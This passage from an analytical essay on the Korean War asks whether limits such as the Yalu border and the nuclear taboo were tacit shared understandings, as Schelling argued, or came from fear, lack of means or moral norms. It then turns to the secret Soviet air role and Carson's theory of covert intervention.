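The third view, moral revulsion, applies only to nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) thinks deterrence cannot explain two facts. First, the United States did not use the bomb even against enemies that could not retaliate with one, and in the early 1950s the Soviet Union could do little to threaten American territory. Second, American nuclear weapons did not stop China from attacking American troops. Tannenwald suggests that countries without the bomb may have felt safer making such attacks because they knew how widely people condemned its use.

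She defines a norm as a shared expectation about behaviour that is also a standard of right and wrong, and a taboo as an especially strong norm against something people regard as dangerous. The taboo is the belief that nobody should use the weapon, which she distinguishes from the fact that nobody has used it. In her account, this belief was only starting to form during the Korean War. She claims that the restraint is harder to explain without it, but not that it explains most of the restraint.

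Her main evidence is that the burden of proof shifted. In 1945 it fell on the few officials who had doubts about bombing Japan. Truman's secretary of war, Henry Stimson, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that world opinion would react very differently to atomic and ordinary bombing, even if the military results were the same. The official wrote that the atomic bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

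A norm can restrain a leader who doesn't share it. Tannenwald calls its effect instrumental when a leader counts other people's revulsion as a drawback, and substantive when the leader thinks the act itself is wrong. She sees personal abhorrence in Truman but mostly an instrumental effect on Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. In March 1953 the two men agreed privately that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They had nothing to gain by inventing a taboo that got in their way, so this is good evidence that they believed it existed. Truman's statement that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people is weaker evidence of his abhorrence, because he made it years later, when he had reason to present the decision as a moral one.

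The norm may also have affected some of the practical reasons for restraint. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs said that Korea offered few useful targets and that the stockpile was too small to risk in Asia. Tannenwald notices that officers tended to find good targets if they wanted to use the bomb and none if they opposed its use. She thinks Truman's distaste for nuclear weapons was partly why American forces were badly prepared to use them on a battlefield.

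The size of the stockpile gives a clearer way to separate scarcity from revulsion as reasons for restraint. It grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, and Tannenwald thinks scarcity was no longer a constraint by then. A shortage of bombs can't explain restraint after that, although fear of a wider war still could.

Revulsion can restrain a president even without fear of a wider war. If a president were certain that using the bomb wouldn't widen the war, p in the earlier calculation would be 1, the expected loss from a wider war would be zero, and the gain of 2 would make the breach worthwhile. But a president who put the moral and political harm of the act at 3 would still refuse.

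Tannenwald also disagrees with Schelling about where the line between nuclear and ordinary weapons came from. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) argues that focal points are not "natural or intrinsic" and that people had to create this one. Some held that a weapon is morally neutral and that only its use can be right or wrong. Others wanted to forbid nuclear weapons altogether. Peace movements, the UN and states without the bomb helped this second view slowly win, despite resistance from the American government. Schelling also thought people could strengthen or weaken the line. But his theory would work for any line both sides could recognise, whereas Tannenwald thinks this one drew much of its force from an older belief that killing noncombatants is wrong.

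### The charge of hindsight

A more general criticism is that Schelling looked back at a war that had stayed limited and described the result as a bargain. Military Strategy Magazine asks whether there was any bargaining if the warring parties did not behave as if they were bargaining. American officials often argued about Europe, Britain and MacArthur, and those arguments had little to do with signalling to China.

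Salience makes the problem worse, because almost any line stands out for some reason. If American bombing had stopped at the 40th parallel or the edge of a mountain range, a supporter of Schelling's theory could have cited the round number or the mountains. The theory doesn't explain why the bombing stopped at the Yalu, because it could account for any other line equally well after the fact.

The magazine also doubts that historians can recover why a leader made a decision. The papers often appear decades later, and even the very full records of the Cuban missile crisis don't isolate a single reason. The magazine quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that nobody can ever demonstrate why something has not occurred. This difficulty is serious, but it applies as much to the rival explanations as to Schelling's, because fear of the Soviet Union and moral revulsion are also offered as reasons why something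 did not occur.

The magazine's best example from Korea is the dispute over prisoners. Both sides treated forced return as non-negotiable, though they were willing to compromise on most other things. Enemies can therefore bargain over some matters in a war and not others, so evidence of an understanding about the Yalu does not show that there was one about Pusan.

In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) makes the related complaint that Schelling and his colleagues often relied on a "simplistic reading of the past". He is referring to surprise attacks and arms races, not Korea, but he also discusses a memo Schelling wrote during the 1961 Berlin crisis, which proposed using nuclear strikes mainly to send messages about risk. Paul Nitze, who had directed the State Department's policy planning during the Korean War, objected that if one side used three bombs, the other might use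 six, then the first twelve, until somebody decided to strike first in earnest. Gavin adds that the Soviets might have mistaken such strikes for the start of an all-out attack.

An enemy that can misread a nuclear explosion can certainly misread a pause in the bombing. Schelling would reply that this is why limits have to be simple. Nitze's sequence of three, six and twelve even resembles Schelling's argument that a government which allows itself ten bombs has no good reason to stop at ten.

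Defenders of Schelling can also answer the charge of hindsight by narrowing the theory's claim to where limits will fall once leaders want them, leaving the reasons for wanting them to other explanations. Fear of the Soviet Union gave Truman a reason to limit the war, but it does not explain why he stopped exactly at the Yalu. He might have allowed raids on a few Chinese airfields far from any Soviet forces, or kept his bombers well south of the river to be safe. Tannenwald concedes that a theorist of Schelling's kind could similarly argue that a complete ban on nuclear weapons won out over a partial one because it was the clearest line to agree on.

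This defence narrows the theory, so it no longer explains why there was any restraint at all. Its supporters also have to say beforehand which lines count as distinctive. The narrower theory can still be tested. A limit that ran through unmarked country, or one that allowed small nuclear weapons but forbade large ones, would be strong evidence against it.

Tannenwald compares explanations by asking what historians should find in the records if each were true. If only material interests mattered, officials should have discussed costs, risks and military usefulness. If a norm mattered, some of them should have mentioned a taboo or said that using the bomb was simply wrong. The table applies the same method to all four views and adds three other kinds of evidence.

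| | Shared expectations (Schelling) | Each side's own fears and priorities | Lack of means | Moral and political norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders said in private | They asked how the enemy would read a step across the line, and what it would then feel free to do | They weighed Soviet entry, Europe, allies and the supply of bombs, and said little about the enemy's restraint | They wanted to attack and complained that they could not | They called the act wrong, or complained that other people's revulsion tied their hands |
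| How the other side answered breaches | It answered those it noticed, or took care to treat them as accidents; if it let them pass, the limit weakened | Its answer depended on the damage and the risk of a wider war; a breach did not by itself end its own restraint | There was little to answer until the means arrived | Allies, neutrals and the public condemned the act, whether or not the enemy retaliated |
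| What happened when means grew | The limit held as long as both sides still expected it to | Restraint loosened as scarcity or fear eased | The attacks began | Restraint lasted even when bombs were plentiful |
| Which lines the limits followed | Simple lines that stood out to both sides, usually all-or-none | Lines that followed the danger, such as distance from Soviet territory, and moved with it | The edge of an aircraft's range or of its fighter cover | The whole class of weapon that people abhorred, whatever its size; no prediction about rivers or ports |

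## Was the Yalu a shared limit? The border and the Manchurian air bases

The Yalu limit is the best documented of the Korean War's limits, at least on the American side. Officials in Washington wrote down their rules for the border, argued about them by cable and explained most of the changes. By the spring of 1951 they treated their restraint as conditional on China's. But they had begun holding back much earlier, when China had nothing to offer in return.

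### Staying clear of the border

When the Joint Chiefs first allowed MacArthur to send aircraft and ships north of the 38th parallel, at the end of June 1950, they told him to stay "well clear" of the frontiers of Manchuria and the Soviet Union. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Schnabel and Watson, 1998), their official history, adds that the State Department wanted a further precaution and had the air force brief every pilot on the order. Neither China nor the Soviet Union was openly in the war, and the rule was meant to avoid bringing them in.

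The Americans were more careful near Soviet territory than near China. From August 1950, reconnaissance aircraft could fly up to the Yalu but had to stop short of the Soviet border. In April 1951 Ridgway told his air and naval commanders to keep 20 miles from Soviet territory and three miles from Chinese territory, unless they were directly supporting UN operations. On 1 May the Joint Chiefs set the distance from Soviet territory at 15 miles, and at the end of the month they cut it to 12.

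Schelling's theory can't explain a choice between 15 miles and 12, because Soviet observers could hardly have told the two rules apart. The distances reflected how much Washington feared a clash with the Soviet Union. But they were also safety margins to keep lost pilots from crossing the border, which was still the limit that mattered.

In the autumn of 1950 the State Department suggested that American aircraft stop at a fixed latitude rather than at the Yalu, perhaps at 39°30′ north, which was already the limit of the naval blockade. The Joint Chiefs refused on 1 November and kept the river as the limit, because UN troops were advancing towards it and would need air support all the way. They did not argue, as a follower of Schelling would, that China could never have picked out 39°30′ from the pattern of bombing.

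### Attacks by mistake

On 28 August 1950 China complained that American aircraft had attacked targets in Manchuria, and the Soviet Union protested to the Security Council on its behalf. The Joint Chiefs immediately told MacArthur to take particular care. An investigation found that two fighters had strayed over the Yalu and strafed an airstrip near Andong (Antung in the American papers).

A more dangerous mistake followed on 8 October, when two American aircraft strafed an airfield in Siberia about 60 miles beyond the border. The Joint Chiefs again repeated their orders before they had confirmed the Soviet complaint, which turned out to be true. The United States apologised at the UN and offered to pay for the damage. The State Department recorded that the air group's commander lost his post and that the two pilots faced disciplinary action.

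As Schelling's account predicts, the side at fault tried hard to show that it had not meant to cross the line, and the other side complained without retaliating. However, both attacks happened before Chinese troops openly fought the UN. China and the Soviet Union had little reason to enter a war over a strafed airfield, so their restraint is weak evidence of how they would have responded to a deliberate raid later.

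Chinese anti-aircraft batteries in Manchuria had been firing across the Yalu since mid-August. Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes them shooting at UN aircraft that were still south of the river. By late October they had shot down one aircraft and damaged another. MacArthur reported six such cases to the UN, according to Time's *winter war*. The batteries stayed off limits, so at this stage the border restricted American bombing but not Chinese anti-aircraft fire.

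### The Korean end of the bridges

On 5 November 1950, after Chinese troops had driven back some of his leading units, MacArthur ordered two weeks of bombing across North Korea. The targets included the Korean ends of the bridges on the Manchurian border. The most important pair, at Sinuiju opposite Andong, were about 3,000 feet long.

MacArthur did not ask permission. His staff mentioned the plan in a routine teleconference, and Washington might have learned of it too late if his air commander, General George Stratemeyer, had not also told the air force about the order. Stratemeyer's message arrived about three and a half hours before take-off. Robert Lovett, the deputy secretary of defense, took it to Acheson and to Dean Rusk, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East.

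Rusk pointed out that the United States had promised to consult Britain before doing anything that might affect Manchuria. American diplomats were also trying to get the Security Council to act on the Chinese intervention, and bombs falling on the Chinese side of the river would make that harder. Rusk also worried that China might invoke its treaty with the Soviet Union. Acheson telephoned Truman, who had gone home to Missouri to vote, and Truman postponed the attack until MacArthur had explained why he needed it. The Joint Chiefs stopped all bombing within five miles of the border, 80 minutes before the B-29s were due to leave Japan.

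MacArthur answered that men and equipment were pouring over the bridges and threatened his command with destruction. Two days earlier he had advised Washington against hasty conclusions. Truman was still uneasy but deferred to the commander on the spot. The Joint Chiefs let MacArthur bomb the Korean end of the bridges and warned him that the enemy might escalate in response to "what they might well construe as an attack on Manchuria".

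American leaders asked how China would interpret a step towards the line, which fits Schelling's account. They also worried about Britain, the UN and the Soviet Union, which fits the rival account. Nobody in these exchanges suggested that China was holding anything back that it might now use.

Bombing only half of a bridge was hard. General Emmett O'Donnell, who commanded the bombers, told the Senate in 1951 that his crews could not fly over "an inch" of Manchuria. Because of a bend in the river, they could approach the Andong bridges on only one course. Gunners on the Chinese bank placed their batteries along that course and forced the bombers above 20,000 feet. Enemy fighters flew level with them on the far side of the river, then climbed and turned in to attack just before the bombs fell.

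American aircraft had cut four of the twelve bridges that linked Korea with its northern neighbours by 5 December, when the attacks stopped. By then the Yalu had frozen in many places, and large numbers of Chinese troops had crossed before the bombing began. The rule stayed in force despite these poor results. In April 1951 between 30 and 40 B-29s dropped over 300 tons of bombs on one railway bridge at Sinuiju, again at the Korean end, according to a communiqué circulated by the United Nations (1951).

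O'Donnell's testimony is the best evidence that both sides recognised the limit, although he had a poor result to explain and his account of the fighters came from his crews' reports. The gunners and pilots at Andong could see where the bombers turned, and they based their plans on the Americans staying south of the river.

Even if China counted on the other side to respect the Yalu border, it was not necessarily giving anything in exchange.

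American promises seem to have been less convincing than what the bombers did. On 10 November the United States and five other governments proposed a Security Council resolution that would have declared the Chinese frontier "inviolate", but the Council never adopted it. The Joint Chiefs disliked the word because it seemed to guarantee a refuge to attacking aircraft. On 16 November Truman said publicly that the United States had never intended to carry the war into China. In a broadcast the next day, Beijing scorned such assurances and accused the Americans of planning to invade Manchuria. The broadcast was propaganda, so it is a poor guide to what Mao believed.

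### Six or eight miles into Manchuria

Soviet-built jets could take off from Manchuria, attack UN aircraft and be back across the Yalu within minutes. MacArthur complained about this on 7 November 1950. The Joint Chiefs wanted to let his pilots follow the attackers six or eight miles over the border, a practice known as hot pursuit. For a few days that month, Defense Secretary Marshall, Secretary of State Acheson and President Truman were also ready to allow it.

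The State Department consulted allies first, approaching Britain, Canada, France, the Netherlands and Australia on 13 November. All five objected because they feared a wider war and wanted the UN to take any such decision. The American ambassador in The Hague warned that the Dutch, and possibly other NATO members, might dissociate themselves from the United States if it went ahead alone. Johnson's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a French diplomat asking whether Washington was consulting his government or merely informing it. American intelligence also picked up a report that a Soviet diplomat in Beijing had told the Indian ambassador that the Soviet air force would fight if the UN bombed Manchuria.

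Washington dropped the idea. Schnabel and Watson add that enemy air attacks never became heavy enough to force it to think again.

This episode counts against a simple version of Schelling's theory. Truman approved hot pursuit across the river in principle, and did not order it because the allies objected. Schelling could still explain why the proposal was a bad one. A Chinese radar operator who saw American jets over Manchuria could not have known that they meant to turn back after eight miles. The allies also feared that the fighting would spread, but there is no sign that they reasoned about where the Chinese would expect a pursuit to end.

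### What a major air attack would cost China

By early 1951 Washington was thinking differently about the Manchurian bases. On 5 April the Joint Chiefs drafted an order to match the warning meant for the French prime minister. It would allow MacArthur to attack air bases in Manchuria and on China's Shandong peninsula if a "major" air attack on UN forces came from outside Korea.

The next day General Bradley read the draft to the British ambassador, Sir Oliver Franks, and to Lord Tedder, who represented the British chiefs of staff. Nitze described the meeting in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Bradley had a chart showing about 800 aircraft on some 90 airfields in North Korea, Manchuria and north China. Franks gave the impression that London thought such figures might be exaggerated. He said his ministers would not let the American Joint Chiefs make a decision like this for everyone, and he wanted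 a public warning before any retaliation. Admiral Forrest Sherman, the head of the US Navy, asked whether the warning could come before a Chinese attack instead of after.

Tedder thought the test should be how much damage the attack did, and said that air raids often seem worse at the time than they turn out to be. When Nitze asked about an attack on Japan, Franks said that he could speak only for himself, but "that would be it".

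Truman approved the order on 6 or 7 April, but the Joint Chiefs had not sent it to MacArthur when he lost his command on 11 April. Ridgway asked for the same power on 27 April and got it the next day. The Joint Chiefs told him to seek their advice first if at all possible, because the United States would need its allies' support and the use of their bases if the war spread.

Truman agreed in advance that Chinese bases would lose their protection if a major air attack came from them, so he was treating the limit as reciprocal. Fear of the Soviet Union alone would have given Washington no reason to plan to bomb Manchuria in reply to a Chinese attack. The planned retaliation also matched the attack, since it would hit the same kind of target that China had attacked.

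A more ordinary explanation is that an army under heavy air attack wants to destroy the enemy's airfields, whether or not there has been any understanding about them. The word "major" supports this reading. A strictly reciprocal rule would have let the Americans cross the Yalu after the first Chinese bomb south of some recognised line, but this order applied only when an attack was large enough to endanger UN forces. Japan seems to have been different, since Franks did not say how big an attack on Japan would have to be.

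The "major" test would also have been harder for China to work out than an all-or-none limit. China could see that the Americans did not bomb north of the Yalu, but it could not have known how many raids on UN troops would change that, and the order was secret. The Chinese could learn from Bradley's public testimony in the MacArthur hearings that Washington valued their restraint in the air, but not what would happen if they abandoned it. So the order is good evidence of how Washington understood the limit, but much weaker evidence that China understood it the same way.

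Retaliation was never automatic, either. In February 1953, Clark asked for authority to attack the Manchurian bases whenever he judged that enemy air operations threatened his forces (Clark, 1953, *The Commander in Chief, Far East (Clark) to the Joint Chiefs*). The Joint Chiefs agreed with him about the threat, but they told him to report the facts and recommend action, and kept the decision for themselves. Washington had set out in advance how it would retaliate, but still wanted to decide at the time whether to do it.

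### Rashin and the power station on the Yalu

American rules also protected some targets inside North Korea but close to the border. Washington dropped two of these exemptions during the war but kept the ban on bombing Manchuria to the end.

When the State Department objected to the first raid on Rashin, in August 1950, Truman sided with his military advisers. He changed his mind because of an incident hundreds of miles away, over the Yellow Sea. On 4 September American naval fighters shot down an aircraft that, by the American account, had fired on them, and a destroyer recovered the body of a Soviet officer. Three days later Bradley asked to bomb Rashin again, saying that most of the Soviet tanks sent to North Korea passed through the port and that it held about a quarter of the country's oil.

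Acheson replied that the Soviet leaders had an "almost pathological sensitivity" about their borders and might attack the American aircraft, reoccupy North Korea or lend it strategic bombers. Truman leaned towards Acheson's view.

MacArthur asked again to bomb Rashin in February 1951. He had photographs of about 332 railway wagons there, and he pointed out that UN aircraft had often flown nearby without any Soviet reaction. Marshall and Lovett thought it useless to ask the president while the State Department was opposed. Ridgway made the same request in August, in *The Commander in Chief, Far East (Ridgway) to the Joint Chiefs*, and Truman agreed. He allowed air attacks only in clear weather and required crews to be briefed on the borders. Ships could not shell the port without further permission, and there was to be "no unusual publicity".

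The other exemption covered the hydroelectric plants on the Yalu, especially the large one at Sui-ho. In November 1950 the Joint Chiefs thought that losing this electricity would severely damage Manchuria's economy, and that China might have entered the war partly to protect the plants. In February 1951 they refused a request to bomb the plants. They lifted the ban on 19 June 1952, with Truman's approval, and four days later UN aircraft attacked five plants, including Sui-ho. The State Department noted that Clark's new authority did not extend to Manchuria.

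Washington permitted an attack on a power station that served Manchuria because the station was in Korea, but continued to forbid attacks on a dirt airstrip near Andong, in China. To an economist, destroying the power station would have looked much more harmful to China than attacking the airstrip. The limit therefore followed the border more closely than it followed the harm done to China.

Rashin fits the other explanation better. No visible line separated it from the towns American bombers were already attacking. Washington spared it when the risk of a Soviet reaction seemed high and bombed it when the risk seemed lower or the supplies there more important. There is no evidence that the Soviet Union knew Rashin was supposed to be off limits, so it is hard to call this a shared limit.

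### Did China choose to spare the South?

If the Yalu was one half of a bargain, China's half was to spare the targets that Bradley had listed for the Senate. Sparing them was restraint only if China could have attacked them.

North Korea's early air raids on the South showed no such restraint. They began at Kimpo and Seoul on the first day of the war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War Korea, 1950-53*. China's plan for air support failed because it lacked airfields inside Korea, which the UN worked hard to deny it. On 9 May 1951 more than 300 aircraft attacked the airfield at Sinuiju, just across the river from Andong, in what another communiqué from the United Nations (1951) called the war's heaviest attack.

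American commanders relied more on distance than on Chinese goodwill to protect their troops from air attack. Korean War Online's *New Direction, New Policy*, another chapter of the Army's history, says the Joint Chiefs did not want a general advance into North Korea in the spring of 1951, partly because every mile would bring UN troops closer to the growing air force in Manchuria. This would have worried them less if they had been confident of an understanding with China about air attacks.

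The argument that the communist side lacked the means to attack UN bases gets weaker as the war goes on. In February 1953 Clark wrote that the enemy had "a broad air capability which he has not yet exploited". He counted 830 jet fighters, 250 piston-engined fighters, 220 piston-engined light bombers and about 100 jet bombers that could reach UN bases in Korea or could easily move to airfields within range. He most feared a surprise attack at night or first light by a few Il-28 jet bombers on the bases of his best fighters, followed by at least 50 more bombers escorted by 400 MiGs.

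China made no major air attack on these bases even after it had bombers that could reach them, and even after the bombing of Sui-ho. This suggests that it had not been sparing them only because they were out of reach.

Clark was asking for permission to bomb Manchuria, so he had a reason to make the threat sound serious. His own figures also suggest that the enemy could not have kept up such an offensive. He expected that within a week only 50 per cent of its aircraft would be fit to fly, down from 90 per cent. He thought the enemy would have to repair airfields around Pyongyang before it could threaten every UN base in South Korea. Pusan, in the far southeast, would have been among the hardest to reach.

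By 1953 the communist side could probably have made a damaging raid on the nearer bases, but might not have been able to follow it up. A government in that position might hold back simply because one successful raid was not worth losing its airfields in Manchuria, even if it had no sense of a shared rule.

The answer also depends on the target:

| Target | Evidence that China could not attack it | Evidence that China chose not to | Which reading fits better |
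|---|---|---|---|
| UN troops at the front | Short-range aircraft needed runways in Korea, and UN bombers kept destroying them | None in 1950–51, when China planned to attack | Lack of means, at least until 1952 |
| Airfields near Seoul | Bombers would have flown beyond their fighter cover | China assigned two bomber divisions to the war in 1951 and released them from March 1952; Clark thought a raid possible in 1953 | Choice, increasingly |
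| Pusan | More than 400 miles from Andong | Nothing specific to Pusan | Lack of means for most of the war |
| Shipping | American carriers and fighters protected it | Clark listed it among the targets of a possible offensive | Unclear |
| Bases in Japan | Clark's estimate covered only an attack limited to Korea | Stalin feared escalation, and an attack would probably have brought retaliation against China | Unclear, with fear of the reply a likely reason |

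Bradley was therefore claiming too much if he meant that China had deliberately spared everything on his list. There is a fairly good case that China chose to spare the airfields around Seoul in the last 18 months of the war, but a poor case that it chose to spare Pusan.

Chinese and Soviet records could settle the matter, because the communist leaders discussed the air war among themselves. On 4 September 1952 Kim Il Sung told Stalin, with Zhou Enlai and Peng Dehuai present, that the overall situation was favourable apart from the bombing, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation between Stalin, Kim Il Sung, Pak Heon-yeong* (1952). Kim had good reason to want the enemy bombed in return.

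The most useful document would be a proposal to bomb a particular target in the South, made when bombers could reach it, and the reason it was refused. If Mao or Stalin refused because the Americans would then bomb Andong, China was observing a reciprocal limit. If the air force replied that its bombers would never get through, then distance and American fighters were what protected Pusan. A refusal that mentioned only the danger of a world war would support the view that each side held back because of its own fears.

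Standing orders to Chinese aircrews would also help. American pilots had written instructions to stay south of the Yalu even when their targets were on the other side. The closest Chinese equivalent would be an order from the same period forbidding Chinese bombers to cross a named line even when they had the fuel and escort to do so.

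## The Soviet pilots: how a broken limit survived in secret

Soviet fighter pilots did have such an order, which barred them from chasing enemy aircraft south of a line from Pyongyang to Wonsan, across the narrow waist of North Korea. The order helped hide their presence. From November 1950, Soviet and American pilots fought each other over North Korea for more than two years, and neither government admitted it.

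### Orders to stay out of reach

Lineer (1993), in *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement*, takes much of the Soviet side from articles that G. Lobov, a retired Soviet general, published from 1990. Lobov described a corps of about 26,000 men, with fighters and anti-aircraft guns, that protected the communist supply lines. Moscow rotated divisions through the corps, so many more people served in it. John Schuessler, writing in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), gives an estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel over the whole war.

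The pilots flew from Chinese airfields in Manchuria, in MiG-15s with North Korean markings. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *A U.S. Navy vs. Soviets Overwater Dogfight, 18 November 1952*, they had orders not to cross the UN lines or fly over the sea, because a captured pilot would have revealed the Soviet role. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* reports that Stalin personally barred Ivan Kozhedub, the leading Soviet fighter pilot of the Second World War, from combat missions because he was too famous.

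These rules made the fighting harder. Lobov wrote that the Americans took advantage of the line the Soviet pilots could not cross, and that American fighters attacked Soviet aircraft taking off and landing in Manchuria despite their own ban on crossing the Yalu. Because the whole operation was secret, each new division arrived with only a vague idea of how its predecessors had fought. The disguise was also imperfect, and in early 1953 American pilots met MiGs with the plain red star of the Soviet air force.

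### What Washington knew and would not say

The pilots revealed their presence by speaking Russian on the radio. The CIA's secret bulletin *Russian pilots identified in Korean War* (March 1951) describes urgent conversations in excellent Russian between aircraft and Soviet ground radar stations in Korea. American officials had suspected for some time that Soviet pilots were flying, but the CIA called this the first acceptable evidence. By the following winter, American intelligence agencies wrote of a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) reports that the agencies thought as many as 30,000 Russians were involved.

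Lineer found no record of a discussion about whether to expose the Soviet pilots, so he imagines Truman choosing between exposing them, concealing them and leaving exposure to chance. Lineer thinks exposure would have led to a third world war, because an angry public would have forced Truman to ask Congress to declare war on the Soviet Union. Lineer is too sure of this. Americans knew that Chinese troops were killing their soldiers, and many wanted to attack China, but Truman still refused.

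Decisions about publicity are better evidence. In January 1953 an American psychological warfare board asked to add Russian-language broadcasts and leaflets to its campaign to persuade enemy troops to defect. Officials refused, because anyone who saw a leaflet in Russian could have guessed that Americans were fighting Russians. Prisoners who came home that spring said they had seen Soviet pilots in uniform, and one prisoner had lived a few hundred yards from the pilots' airfield. The government classified their accounts. In November 1953 officials working on prisoner-of-war matters recorded that there was to be "no unfavorable publicity concerning Soviet participation".

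A simpler explanation, that Washington wanted to hide its ability to listen to Soviet radio traffic, would account only for keeping the intercepts secret. A returned prisoner's story or a leaflet in Russian would have revealed nothing about them.

Washington kept open the option of breaking its silence. In late 1953 the Eisenhower administration was preparing to tell the UN that the communist side had committed atrocities against prisoners. One official noted that the administration was holding back the evidence of Soviet troops "for rebuttal purposes". The American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, told the General Assembly that Russian officers had run the prison camps, but he did not mention the pilots.

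### The fight off Vladivostok

On 18 November 1952 three American carriers were in the Sea of Japan, closer to the Soviet port of Vladivostok than they had ever been. Their aircraft were attacking targets in the far northeast of Korea, including the port of Najin (Rashin in American papers). Seven MiG-15s took off from a Soviet airfield. The CIA's *USSR-based MIG-15's engage US Navy jets off Korea* (1952) states that a Soviet controller at Vladivostok directed them "to give battle" and that the two sides met about 65 miles south of the city.

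The carrier *Oriskany* had launched four Panther jets, which were about 100 knots slower than the MiGs. A fuel-pump warning kept two of them near the ship. Lieutenant Royce Williams hit one MiG, and his wingman followed it down, which left Williams alone with the other six. He stayed in tight turns and fired at any MiG that crossed his sights until he had used all 760 rounds. Then a shell tore a hole in his wing, but he still landed on the carrier. Stanley Holm, another pilot on the *Oriskany*, recalled that when he heard the alarm he knew at once that the MiGs were Russian, and thought a third world war might be starting.

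A secret radio unit on the cruiser *Helena* had been listening to the Soviet side, and the CIA soon reported who the pilots were. Its analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had set a line well out to sea, beyond any waters it claimed, and would defend it. They inferred this limit from Soviet behaviour, as Schelling expected rivals to do. However, nothing at sea marked the line, and the analysts could not tell from a single fight where it was.

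George's (1955) once top-secret study for the US Air Force, *Case Studies of Actual and Alleged Overflights, 1930-1953*, traces what each government said after the fight. The US Navy suspected that the MiGs were Soviet but decided not to say so, and the Joint Chiefs agreed. The following March, after an exaggerated story about a hundred Soviet MiGs, the Navy denied it and said that the aircraft were unmarked and presumably Chinese or North Korean, although the CIA had identified them as Soviet four months earlier. George found no sign that Moscow ever publicised the fight.

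In Manchuria, the Soviet Union had gone to great trouble to disguise its pilots. These MiGs came straight from a Soviet base, and it was mainly the American government that hid this.

Williams received a Silver Star in 1953, with credit for one MiG destroyed and one damaged. The people who wrote his citation had not seen the radio intelligence. In June 1989 the Soviet army's newspaper confirmed that Soviet pilots had fought Americans in Korea, but Russian sources revealed only after the Cold War that at least four Soviet pilots had died in his fight. The Navy raised his award to a Navy Cross in 2023, and President Trump gave him the Medal of Honor on 24 February 2026. The U.S. Navy's *Secretary of War inducts Naval Aviator and Medal of Honor recipient* (2026) credits him with three MiGs shot down and a fourth severely damaged.

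The government withheld the proof that the enemy pilots in Williams's fight were Soviet, but the fight itself was never secret. His squadron commander described it fairly accurately in 1953 in *Stag*, a popular magazine. The U.S. Navy (2026) nonetheless wrote in a caption published in July that the engagement with "seven Soviet MiG-15s" stayed classified for more than 50 years.

### Why enemies might keep each other's secrets

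The political scientist Austin Carson gives the fullest explanation of this behaviour in *Secret Wars* (2018). He argues that governments hide their part in other countries' wars, and sometimes help a rival hide its part, because both sides want to keep the war from growing. He calls this collusion, by which he means a tacit understanding rather than a deal.

If Truman had announced in 1951 that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, he would have come under pressure to retaliate, and Stalin might then have felt he had to respond. As long as the public didn't know, Truman could let the attacks pass without seeming to back down.

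Each government can also learn something from the other's secrecy. By sending pilots in disguise, Stalin showed that he cared enough about North Korea to fight for it but did not want an open war. Washington detected the pilots and said nothing, which showed that it didn't want one either. Austin Carson adds in an interview with E-International Relations (2019) that a government that exposes a breach suggests it doesn't care much about the limit.

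Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article on the Korean air war, borrows the idea of a "backstage" from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday social life to the theatre. Rivals can see each other go beyond the war's limits backstage, while the public sees only the performance. In Korea, the public saw a war that the Soviet Union appeared to have stayed out of.

Carson sets his theory against two more familiar explanations of secrecy. A government may hide an operation to gain a military advantage, or because its public does not want to fight. Both can explain why a government hides its own operations, but they don't easily explain why it would hide its enemy's.

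Carson tests the theory on interventions in Spain in the 1930s, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Schuessler reports that it predicts both the outcome and the reasons for it in 12 of 16 interventions. That is a good score, but it depends on Carson's reading of records that governments had often tried to conceal. Winter-Levy writes that German officials in the Spanish case tracked the secret Soviet involvement and adjusted their own to avoid strengthening hawks in Britain and France.

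A breach could become public without becoming dangerous. Moscow almost immediately announced the American attack on its Siberian airfield in October 1950, and George notes that it neither threatened to retaliate nor followed up its protest with propaganda. But the United States could truthfully call that attack a mistake, which neither government could have said of a Soviet air corps that had been fighting for months.

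### What the reviewers doubted

Jessica Weeks, another reviewer in the roundtable, doubts that secrecy is as attractive to elected leaders as Carson supposes. A leader who conceals a military response can look weak, and may be in worse trouble if the secret leaks. Carson concedes that he had not developed this point, but replies that leaders can fight openly in one place while hiding the riskier operations elsewhere. Truman was already fighting openly in Korea, but his critics still accused him of weakness.

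Weeks also suggests that the type of government might explain both the risk and the secrecy, because dictators may be more willing to start dangerous interventions and better able to hide them. Carson answers that Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all used covert intervention, and that the danger of a wider war also depends on what opponents and outside powers do.

Schuessler sees a tension in the theory, asking why a wider war should be hard to avoid if it would be so terrible for everyone. Carson answers that governments can slide into one through a series of retaliations that nobody meant to go so far.

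That reply does not answer Schuessler's other point. He thinks governments fight in secret when they care about a war but could accept losing it, and he would not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Lineer thinks neither side could accept losing Korea. From mid-1951, however, both could accept a draw. If UN forces had been about to overrun North Korea again, Stalin might have had to choose between losing it and fighting openly. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat, M. S. Kapitsa, said that Moscow had been prepared to send five divisions if that happened.

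Five divisions would have been very hard to hide. Dan Reiter, the third reviewer, makes the same point about China, arguing that it could not have saved North Korea with a force small enough to keep secret. Carson agrees that large ground forces are hard to hide, but notes that a government can still refuse to acknowledge them, as China did with its "volunteers".

Reiter also asks why a denial matters when everyone who matters already knows the truth. Winter-Levy mentions a legal reason. Customary international law develops from what states do, but an act that a state refuses to admit cannot serve as evidence of its practice. A similar argument applies to unwritten limits. If Moscow had openly defended its right to send pilots, Washington would have had to accept or reject that right. Because Moscow denied sending them, Washington could avoid that choice and treat the old rule as still in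 force.

### Who has to recognise the limit

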